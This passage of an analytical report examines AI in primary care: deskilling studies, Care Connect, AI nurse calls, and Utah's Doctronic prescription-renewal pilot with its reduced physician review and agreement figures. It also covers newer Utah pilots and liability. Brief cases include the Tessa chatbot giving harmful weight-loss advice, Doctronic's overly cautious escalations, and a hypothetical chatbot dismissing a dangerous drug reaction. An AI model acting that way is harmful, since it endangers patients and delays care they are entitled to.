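*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists another published objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The point about adenomas per examination is weak, because the average fell by about the same proportion as the detection rate, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, because their number hardly changed.

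Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had the tool. If they had lost only the ability to work alone, the AI should have brought them back to about their old level. A change in the patients or the workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead think earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

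### A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The doctors judged polyp size by eye.

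| | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse after losing access to the AI. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it but did not clearly keep that gain afterwards.

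Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish effect may therefore be temporary and reflect a lapse in attention more than a loss of ability. That would reassure a hospital that abandons its AI tools more than one that keeps them. A clinic with an intake chatbot would resemble the Polish centres, because its doctors would work without the software only occasionally, perhaps during an outage.

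The Norwegian trial can't rule out a smaller version of the Polish effect, because its estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a moderate decline. Those doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

Together, these studies suggest that deskilling can happen in colonoscopy but don't establish it. In patient interviews, deskilling has been argued but not demonstrated. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' unaided performance and found only the Polish study. Spotting a polyp on a screen is very different from deciding what to ask a patient next. The risk could be greater in interviews, because a doctor with a polyp detector still does the whole colonoscopy, while a doctor who gets a finished history may skip the interview. It could also be smaller, because most doctors who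 receive a chatbot's summary still talk to the patient, as those at the Boston clinic did.

### Trainees who start with the answer

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which experienced doctors lose a skill they already have, from "never-skilling", in which a trainee fails to develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it to her. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which a clinician adopts an AI system's errors.

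BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) uses chest pain to explain how never-skilling might happen. In a US study of more than 42 million emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1 per cent of patients had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. More than half had a cause outside the heart. A trainee therefore has to consider several explanations and work out which questions will distinguish them. If AI always writes the first list of diagnoses, she practises comparing diagnoses but not coming up with them.

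This argument has no trial data behind it, but it matters especially for oversight. A doctor who reviews a chatbot's interview has to notice the questions it didn't ask. She probably learned to do that by taking hundreds of histories herself and sometimes forgetting a question. If a hospital hands all first histories to software, its reviewers in ten years may not have taken enough of them to notice what is missing.

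Some trainees share the worry. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with German doctors training in general practice, who commonly formed their own ideas about a diagnosis before using AI to challenge them. Some said that heavier use could stop them from learning to reason independently. Experts raise the same concern about medical students in Cottingham's *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (2026). Both sources report opinions, and people are poor judges of skills they haven't acquired.

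The few measured results on trainees point the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish doctors who trained with a polyp detector later performed better on quality measures than those who trained without one. The study included only six doctors, so one or two unusually good ones could account for the result.

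*Real-World Impact and Educational Effectiveness of an AI-Powered Medical History-Taking System* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 478 medical students at Shantou University in China could choose to practise history-taking on a chatbot that played the patient. In the month before their practical exam, 205 students tried it. The researchers matched 157 of them with similar students who had not used it, and the users scored about 2 points higher out of 70. However, students who chose extra practice may have been keener in ways that matching on age, sex and earlier marks could not capture, and those who practised most did not score significantly higher than the rest.

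The students in this study interviewed software, which gave them more interviews than they would otherwise have had, whereas an intake chatbot takes over interviews that trainees would otherwise conduct. None of these studies followed trainees whose patients had already given their history to a chatbot, so never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, is still untested for history-taking.

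### Knowing the patient

Continuity of care means that each clinician can see what the others have found, they all follow the same plan, and ideally the patient keeps returning to someone who knows her. A doctor who has treated a woman's blood pressure for ten years can tell that today's reading is odd for her, even if it would be ordinary in someone else. The doctor may also remember that the woman once stopped her tablets when money was short. Observational studies have repeatedly linked seeing the same doctor with fewer hospital admissions and lower mortality, although people with more settled lives may also find it easier to keep a doctor, which could explain part of the link.

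If a patient's conversation with a chatbot never reaches her record, her doctor works from incomplete information. *Digital self-management for chronic disease care* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a review of apps, monitoring devices and chatbots, identifies this as the main weakness of tools that patients use by themselves. Such tools may inform and motivate people without any clear route into clinical decisions. Even when the conversation is in the record, the doctor can read what the patient typed but has missed the chance to get to know her.

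In KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only*, critics argue that AI tools can't tell whether patients can afford follow-up care or get to the appointment, and have no information about their families. This overstates the problem a little, since a chatbot can ask about money and transport, and some patients may find those questions easier to answer on a screen. A chatbot has more trouble replacing what a clinician notices without asking, such as that a man who used to drive himself now comes with his daughter.

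Routine contacts also turn up problems by chance. The nurse practitioners at MedStar Health, for example, noticed overdue visits while handling refills. Tammy MacDonald, a Massachusetts patient whose doctor had died suddenly, needed a follow-up appointment after a breast cancer scare. When she later arranged travel vaccinations through an AI-based service, she dealt only with the chatbot before going to the travel clinic. A nurse with MacDonald's chart open might have asked whether she had had that follow-up yet. There is no sign that MacDonald was harmed, but this loss is hard to measure because nobody records the questions a nurse would have asked.

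Software can also make chance discoveries, as it did with the two Boston patients whose charts gave the wrong reason for their visit. The argument that chatbots uncover less than people do is plausible but still unproven.

### Care Connect

MacDonald's service is called Care Connect. Mass General Brigham, the largest hospital network in Massachusetts, launched it in September 2025 with software from K Health. As in K Health's own service, a chatbot interviews the patient before a doctor takes over, in this case by video. KFF Health News reports that twelve doctors initially staffed the service day and night, logging in from around the United States.

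The network's reason was a shortage of doctors. About 15,000 of its patients had lost their primary care doctor and hadn't found another. Ron Walls, its chief operating officer, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI fix primary care?* that people with chronic diseases need frequent contact, which the shortage makes difficult. MacDonald had called ten practices near her home, and the few that offered anything had waits of a year and a half or two years. She spoke to a doctor through Care Connect within about two days. CBS News' *Can't find a doctor?* describes another patient, Rocco Giuliano, who was running low on blood pressure medication and also faced a wait of up to two years.

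These patients no longer had a regular doctor for Care Connect to displace. But some doctors at Mass General Brigham fear that the service will gradually erode access to in-person visits. The network pledged $400 million over five years for primary care, including the Care Connect contract, whose price it would not disclose. These doctors want more of the money spent on hiring and pay. Michael Barnett, an internist involved in a campaign to unionise the network's primary care doctors, called Care Connect "a band-aid for a broken system". Madhuri Rao, another doctor in the campaign, worries that companies could use her conversations with patients to train software that replaces her.

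Helen Ireland, the physician who manages the programme, replies that doctors still make all decisions about care and that most patients still have an in-person doctor. Patients may also choose one of the remote doctors as their permanent doctor. This would preserve some continuity because they could get to know that doctor, but the doctor could never examine them.

The doctors' fear is about the future, so a single year's experience can't confirm or refute it. But it is reasonable, because a network that can offer an appointment within two days has less reason to recruit quickly. The network also planned to open Care Connect to all insured residents of Massachusetts and New Hampshire by February 2026, far more people than the 15,000 patients who had lost their doctors.

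Steven Lin, who heads primary care at Stanford's medical school, would restrict the tool to immediate problems such as rashes and urinary infections. He thinks people with several chronic conditions are best served by a doctor who sees them regularly. Ireland says the remote doctors can also manage diabetes and depression. There is little outcome data that might settle the disagreement. Researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital network that also works with K Health, compared several hundred of the AI's recommendations with doctors' own. The AI was slightly better at identifying critical warning signs and following guidelines. The doctors were better at adapting their plans as they talked further with the patient, but a busy clinician who has an AI summary might be tempted to shorten that conversation. K Health paid for the study, which compared recommendations, not patients' health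 a year later.

### Nurses' calls and the Tessa chatbot

Some hospitals use AI voice agents to call patients before surgery or after they go home, a job traditionally done by nurses. Hippocratic AI, a California company that sells such agents, once advertised them at $9 an hour, far below a nurse's pay. Employers point to staff shortages and say the software makes calls that nobody would otherwise have time to make. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, has organised protests against hospitals' use of AI. It argues that employers want the technology to replace nurses' judgement and reduce staffing.

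The two sides may have different calls in mind. A reminder not to eat before an operation needs little judgement, but on a call to a heart failure patient two days after he leaves hospital, a nurse may hear that he can't finish a sentence without stopping for breath. Cost per hour and the number of calls completed don't measure whether the caller notices such problems. A useful trial would count how many problems nurses and AI agents each uncovered, including those not on the list of questions.

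An older case shows how replacing people with a chatbot can go wrong. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, decided to close its telephone helpline soon after the helpline's staff voted to unionise, but planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. The charity said that more and more callers were in crisis, that its volunteers were not equipped to help them, and that this exposed it to legal liability. The staff saw the closure as retaliation. At the end of May, just as the helpline was closing, the charity took Tessa offline because it had given users weight-loss advice, including to cut calories, that can make an eating disorder worse.

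Researchers had designed Tessa as a scripted programme to help prevent eating disorders, not to replace a helpline. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk, it had reduced concerns about weight and shape. The company that ran Tessa had since added generative AI, so the charity's good evidence was for an earlier version used for a different purpose. When Tessa failed, the charity no longer had the helpline to fall back on.

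### What patients and clinicians might gain

Chatbots may also improve first contact by taking fuller histories and saving doctors time, as the g-AMIE and Boston studies suggested.

However, an employer can use the time a chatbot saves to fit in more appointments instead of lengthening them, and a network with thousands of patients waiting has a strong incentive to do so. In December 2025, each Care Connect doctor was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day, which would leave about 10 to 12 minutes for each patient over an eight-hour shift with no breaks. For patients who are waiting, a short appointment may well be better than none, but the doctor will not get to know them any better.

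The most distinctive gain would be contact between visits, when patients with chronic diseases mostly manage on their own. The results so far are mixed. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which home monitoring reduced hospital admissions or emergency visits for some groups, such as people with chronic lung disease. But a two-year randomised trial of an internet programme for people with several chronic diseases did not significantly reduce admissions. A meta-analysis of European primary care trials found a small improvement in blood pressure and no significant difference in most other outcomes. Patients often stop using the tools within months. Much of this evidence comes from simpler apps and devices, so language models might hold people's interest better.

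More contact can also mean more work for clinicians, who have to read messages and respond to alerts. If nobody has that job, a worrying reading may go unseen.

Chatbots could be particularly helpful while patients wait for specialist advice. In Germany, people with inherited variants in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, can wait six to eight weeks for a specialised second opinion. For *Conversational AI in Hereditary Cancer Care* (2026), Lammert, Lammert and colleagues asked 18 professionals what a chatbot for this period would need. In one of the paper's examples, a 28-year-old carrier whose mother died of ovarian cancer asks whether she will certainly get it too. A general chatbot would typically quote the risk up to the age of 80, about 44 per cent, mention surgery to remove the ovaries and tell her to see a doctor. The proposed system would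 explain that her risk over the next few years is far lower and that guidelines recommend discussing surgery at around 35. It would then direct her to the person responsible for her care.

Nobody has built this system, and the workshops included no patients. But the system would direct the woman back to a clinician who knows her case, whereas a consumer chatbot would leave her to find a clinician on her own.

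Wang and colleagues describe a similar link for high blood pressure. Patients would send weekly readings from home, a pharmacist would adjust their medication under an agreed protocol, and a physician would take over if a reading crossed a safety threshold. After three months, the whole team would review each patient. Under this plan, a patient would hear from her pharmacist more often than she now sees her doctor.

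## What has Utah's prescription pilot shown about withdrawing physician review?

In that plan for high blood pressure, a physician would still review every patient every three months. Utah's agreement with Doctronic goes further, with a schedule for taking doctors out of most prescription renewals. But in the results published so far, doctors were still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The pilot has therefore shown how often doctors agree with the software, but not what happens to patients when doctors stop checking renewals.

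### From request to pharmacy

Doctronic wrote the renewal procedure, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made it part of the agreement. Before discussing a prescription, the chatbot must tell the patient that they are talking to AI, how the company will use their data and where they can complain to the state. The renewal then goes through the identity check, the photographed label, the Surescripts search and the eight-topic interview before it is approved or escalated.

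An outside company verifies the patient's identity, which also stops her from using several accounts to get extra renewals. Image-recognition software reads the label and checks that it has her name. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the system passes the case to a Utah clinician. After the interview, it escalates any case that is complicated or raises a safety concern.

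If the software can't read a patient's label or match her name, she gets an email address for technical support, but a patient whose tablets run out the next day needs a prescriber more.

The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal. The company charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The patient's regular doctor gets no alert when Doctronic renews a prescription. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade magazine, that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. It does send its renewals to Surescripts, so a doctor whose record system is connected can look them up. The lack of an alert matters because doctors sometimes let a prescription run out on purpose so that the patient will come in. The agreement limits the number of renewals before the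 patient must see a clinician, but a video visit with a doctor the patient has never met would count.

### How the agreement reduces review

Accounts of the three phases sometimes differ. In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Some accounts describe physicians reviewing a 10 per cent sample in phase two, while the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a review of each case "soon after the prescription is issued". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed agreement supports the division's account, with physicians reviewing every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the prescription is issued. Monthly sampling starts only in phase three, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

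The agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two. A doctor who reviews a case the next day can stop the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply, but after two months the patient may already have taken about two-thirds of it.

Sources also disagree about what the threshold of 250 counts. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which was not in the agreement at the time but is close to the current rule. An October 2026 version of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the Office has changed the terms so that the pilot no longer advances after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and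 the Office has approved the move.

This is much stricter. The list of permitted drugs, or formulary, has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and metabolic. If the Office's groups match those classes, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. Drugs that few patients request, such as glaucoma drops, will probably stay under prior approval longest. But a group can still advance when most of the prescriptions checked are for its most popular drugs and very few are for the others.

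The agreement also includes a benchmark for how often physicians and the AI system agree, but it sets no pass mark. The Office would therefore already know the result when it decided whether, for example, 91 per cent was good enough.

### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries a licensed prescriber's name, even if no doctor has read it. Ordinarily, a doctor who let prescriptions go out under her name without reading them would risk discipline for unprofessional conduct. But under Section 15(D) of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce Utah's rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician if she relied on the AI system solely by being the named prescriber and did not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider.

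The clause should matter little in phase one, because the physician named on a renewal also reviews the case. It becomes important in phase two, when a renewal can reach the pharmacy before that physician knows about it.

The drafters probably just wanted to keep the normal rules in force for doctors who treat someone, but read literally, the clause also gives her a reason to stay away. If she notices a worrying renewal and calls the patient, or the pharmacist calls her, she has dealt with a patient or another provider and may have lost her protection.

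The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the arrangement differently to the public. In its published answers, the Office assures patients that licensed professionals are responsible for what the AI system does, and that the licensing standards for those professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with section 15(D), because although the standards still exist, the body that enforces them has promised not to enforce them against these doctors. Patients can still sue, but only after an injury. The Office's list of changes to the contract does not mention section 15(D), so the clause presumably still applies.

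### The first five months

In May 2026, the state released results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget reports that Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations to renew. For the other 9 per cent, she wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the drug was still suitable. Physicians considered 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

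Weighting each rate by its share of cases gives an overall rate of agreement of about 85 per cent. The 91 per cent rate applies to 72 per cent of cases and contributes about 65.5 percentage points, and the 69 per cent rate applies to the other 28 per cent and contributes about 19.3.

The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 imaginary requests. It also includes a second review, which the state used for some cases.

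| The system's decision | The physicians' view | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first physician wanted more information, but the second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician found the renewal appropriate | 22 |
| Escalate | The escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | The escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

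The system was overly cautious in 87 of these cases, which delays patients and gives doctors some extra work. The 65 cases in which it was less cautious about renewing than the first physician matter more for safety. In phase one, the physician could hold these renewals back. In phase two, they would go to the pharmacy and a doctor would read them later. In phase three, if the rates stayed the same, a sample of 5 to 10 per cent would include only about three to seven of the 65.

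Most of those 65 renewals would probably do no harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and had rated the risk in each as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside red-team test, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, found potential weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

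The absence of reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because Doctronic must report only the harm it becomes aware of. If a patient's kidneys gradually get worse on a renewed drug, she will probably see her regular doctor, who may not know that an AI system renewed it.

### From 91 to 97 per cent

The state also published a higher figure, 97 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), an economics blog post, describes it as the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians agreed with, and calls the results "very reasonable". A reader could easily assume from this that two physicians had read every case.

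According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the second physician read only the cases that the first had not approved. She thought the renewal was fine in most of them, and counting those as agreement raised the rate from 91 to 97 per cent.

This procedure can only raise the figure, because a second opinion could overturn a rejection but nobody gave the 655 approved renewals in the table a second reading. If a second physician had read those too and objected to 5 per cent, both physicians would have approved only about 86 per cent of the recommended renewals. The 5 per cent is hypothetical, but the published data can't rule it out.

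The second review shows that careful doctors can disagree about whether a renewal needs more information, so it would be unfair to count every objection by the first physician as an error by the software. But the 97 per cent figure therefore measures how often at least one doctor would sign the renewal, rather than how often doctors would make the same decision as the system.

In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* makes the stronger claim that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. The published data can't show how often doctors agree in general, because the second doctor saw only disputed cases and usually disagreed with the first. Measuring general agreement would require two doctors to judge the same ordinary cases independently.

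Even the 91 per cent figure may be too high. The physicians saw the system's recommendation before forming their own opinion, which tends to make doctors defer to it. They also judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. A doctor reviewing that information can ask for a missing blood test but can't allow for a recent hospital stay that the patient forgot to mention.

The number of cases behind these percentages is unclear. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and notes that physicians reported the data themselves. Phase one was still running at the time and was due to end after 250 patients, so the percentages may well cover fewer patients than that, although the Office could have extended the phase. If the 91 per cent figure came from 100 recommendations, for example, the true rate could plausibly be between about 84 and 95 per cent.

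Doctronic had given regulators a much higher figure in its proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published with the agreement. In a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Pavelle and his co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. The task also differed from the pilot's, since a treatment plan for a sore throat rarely depends on last year's kidney tests. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Oskowitz has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The pilot's results don't support that claim, because they compare the system with doctors' opinions and don't measure what happened to patients under either.

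We know even less about the benefits. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had only anecdotes about round-the-clock access, service in several languages and more thorough medical histories. It plans to measure most benefits in the later phases. This order is sensible for protecting patients, but the Office may have to decide whether to reduce physician review before it knows what patients would gain.

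### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the Office to suspend the pilot immediately. Eight physicians and three physician assistants from the 14-member board signed the letter. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment can spend months or years on outdated or second-best treatment.

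The parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, but the board dated it to 6 January, around the time news of the pilot came out. Officials had more than ten weeks before then to tell the board. Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn and to shape policy, and had promised to share the results with it.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office pointed out in a joint reply that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that their suggestions had led to changes. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the purpose of Utah's open-meetings law. The board only advises the Division, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

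The state mainly argued that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop phase one in April, but it did not address the board's larger objection to renewals without a doctor's assessment. The agreement would later reduce the physician review that, by the state's account, made the pilot safe.

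The state did offer the board a larger role. It invited members to look at the data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists to review them.

Other physicians' groups sided with the board. On 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, and its Utah chapter urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight. In a commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warned that once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it got at the start. Doctors' approvals in phase one would then be weak evidence about a changed system in phase three.

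The relationship later improved. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that the board set up an AI working group in 2026, which meets with the Office regularly and comments on proposals before approval. Mello appears on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers. In its slides, the State of Utah asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The working group gives clinicians a say before a pilot begins, but the board has no veto because the Office and the agency that regulates the field keep the power to sign agreements.

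### What the chatbot can't look up

Critics also objected that Doctronic renews drugs without seeing the patient's medical record. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that the record contains important information that Surescripts lacks. For example, a patient on an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug risky. A hospital may also have stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data.

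The Office considered three options. Under option A, Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record or, failing that, giving her a free video visit with one of its clinicians. Under option B, Doctronic would recommend these steps but could still renew the drug if the patient declined both, as long as it recorded her reasons. Option C would have left the pilot as it was. The Office recommended option B.

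It worried that a strict rule would shut out people who have no regular doctor and therefore no accessible record. According to the memorandum, they make up 22.1 per cent of Utah adults. But option A offered these patients a free video visit, so it would have excluded only those who declined the visit or could not manage it, who may be a much smaller group.

The Office's safety argument also conflicts with the formulary in the signed agreement. The memorandum describes the formulary as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and concludes that patients' records would add only modest protection for the rest. But the formulary includes metformin for diabetes, levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and lisinopril, all of which doctors normally monitor with blood tests. The memorandum itself cites kidney function as a reason to consult the record of a patient on metformin.

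Its second safety argument is that physicians were reviewing every renewal in phase one. The state had used the same argument against the licensing board two weeks earlier. In both cases, the argument no longer applies in phase two, when the software could renew a drug without the record or a physician's prior approval.

The memorandum's proposals for particular drugs are stricter. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would first get only a 30-day supply, then see a physician at about 90 days. After that, the patient would have a physician review twice a year, with current test results on file. The Office also wanted people on long-term prednisone, a steroid, to see a physician regularly, and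 people on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, to have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

These proposals are a better way to reduce review than a single threshold for every drug. They keep a doctor involved where a mistake could cause a haemorrhage and let the software do more where it probably wouldn't. They also amount to an admission that the original procedure was too general, since the agreement required the same eight-part interview for blood thinners and vitamin D.

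The Office's strongest argument is about patients who get no renewal at all. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year from causes linked to not taking their medicines as prescribed. Expired prescriptions are one reason people miss their medicines, and a patient who goes without blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is no safer than if a chatbot had renewed them. But people also stop taking medicines because of cost or side effects, or because they forget. Faster renewals would do little for most of them, so we need data from the pilot to know how many lapses it prevents.

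The state has acted on at least part of this. The State of Utah's slides list changes to the pilot, including better requirements on records and continuity of care and clearer terms on liability. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two drugs are also no longer on the formulary. One is flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that the memorandum recommended removing. The other is butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets that can cause dependence. It had been included even though the original agreement promised drugs with low potential for abuse. Both drugs were on the list at launch, although several clinicians had reviewed it beforehand.

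### Legion Health and the later agreements

Utah signed a second agreement on prescription renewals in spring 2026, with Legion Health, a psychiatric care provider. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported the agreement on 8 April, before the licensing board sent its letter. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health providers that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care.

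Legion's system may renew only maintenance drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. It can't renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) or antipsychotics. It must immediately pass patients to a human clinician if they ask for one or if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

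These triggers are well chosen, but they work only if the system detects the problem. A patient in the early stages of mania may feel better than she has in years and report that the drug is working very well. A psychiatrist who knows her might recognize the mania from how fast she talks, but couldn't do so from typed answers.

Legion's agreement and the terms for newer pilots in which AI starts treatment include the pass marks that Doctronic's agreement lacks. In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health's app diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe creams and gels for it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the app's review schedule, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the rate of agreement the app must reach.

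| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior approval | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Agreement with physicians needed to move on | No figure | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement needed | Next 400 patients, weekly |
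| Sampling after that | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

A hard stop is a rule that forces the system to halt, in Nolla's case for example when a patient is pregnant. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall well short of Legion's 98 per cent pass mark, and even 97 per cent would not meet it. Doctronic's formulary includes sertraline and several other SSRIs, so the same kind of prescription is held to that mark in Legion's pilot but to no stated figure in Doctronic's.

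Legion's physicians could reach 98 per cent because the system is excellent or because they approve nearly everything. A company that needs a figure above 98 per cent has an interest in escalating doubtful cases so that they don't count as recommendations, which would be good for patients. But it also has an interest in reviewers who rarely object, so it matters who picks them. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee Nolla's reviews. Nolla was also the first company to meet the board before the state approved its pilot.

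The newer terms have another safeguard that the original Doctronic agreement lacked. In pilots such as Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then automatically returns to full physician review. Doctronic's original agreement requires it to report harm it knows about, but does not include a 24-hour limit or an automatic return to phase one. The Office can end the agreement at any time, but it may be slower to do so because that is a more drastic step.

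The state announced Nolla's pilot on 5 October with two others. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises for women, for example after childbirth. Licensed clinicians will at first review what both systems propose, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Within a year of signing with Doctronic, Utah had gone from renewals to new prescriptions. The new agreements have tighter terms, but the state approved them without any published evidence from a phase in which Doctronic's system worked without prior physician approval.

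### Where the pilot stands

The original agreement ran for 12 months from its signing, until late October 2026, and allowed Doctronic to request one extension of up to a year. In its October answers, however, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it may grant up to two, and that it had yet to decide whether to continue the Doctronic pilot. HealthDay wrote on 4 November that the state had "kept the program", but it was describing the response to the licensing board's protest, so this doesn't establish whether the Office granted an extension.

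The pilot's current phase is also uncertain. Physicians were still approving every renewal when the five-month results came out. The October answers describe how a group of drugs can move to phase two but don't report that any group has. If none has, physicians approved every renewal in advance throughout the first year.

According to the State of Utah's slides, an independent evaluation has been "initiated" and will include outside validation of the data that Doctronic reports. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that in October the state also said outside evaluators would help oversee its healthcare pilots. An evaluator could fill gaps in the first results, for example by publishing the number of cases, giving approved renewals a second reading and checking a sample against patients' full medical records. The records check would be especially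 useful because it would show how often the chatbot and the reviewing physician both missed something because neither could see it.

If the agreement lapses, Doctronic could probably continue much of what it did in phase one, with its chatbot interviewing patients and a physician approving each prescription, much as K Health already does. But the company would lose the state's permission to send a renewal to the pharmacy before a doctor has read it.

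## Who is answerable when an AI system treats a patient?

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril asks a clinic's chatbot for a renewal and mentions that his lip has swollen twice in the past month. The drug can cause this swelling, and the next episode could block his airway. The chatbot tells him the cause was probably something he ate, advises him to keep taking the tablets and proposes a renewal, which a doctor approves. Two weeks later his tongue swells, and he spends three days on a ventilator.

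A patient harmed by a chatbot can sue the doctor, the clinic and the company that built it, but it is hard to predict which would have to pay. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a survey of new laws, counts about 20 state bills on liability for AI tools in 2026. None had passed by the summer, so a court would mostly have to apply rules written for doctors, hospitals and manufacturers.

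### The doctor and the clinic

The doctor is probably the easiest to sue for malpractice. She very likely took on a duty of care to the man when she approved the prescription. A competent doctor who read about the swollen lip would have stopped the drug, and that would probably have spared him the ventilator. Pointing out that the chatbot made the same mistake wouldn't help her much, because her role was to catch it.

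She has a stronger defense if the chatbot never asked about swelling, because she could argue that any competent reviewer would have approved the renewal. The man's lawyers would reply that a competent reviewer knows which questions a lisinopril interview needs. Courts usually settle such disputes by hearing other doctors describe accepted practice, but few doctors have reviewed chatbot interviews long enough to have established one.

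An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if the clinic employs the doctor and the doctor is liable, the clinic is liable too. Telehealth companies often hire doctors as contractors, which makes it harder to hold the company liable this way. The clinic may also have been negligent itself, for example if it chose a poorly tested chatbot or gave the doctor 200 transcripts to read in a shift.

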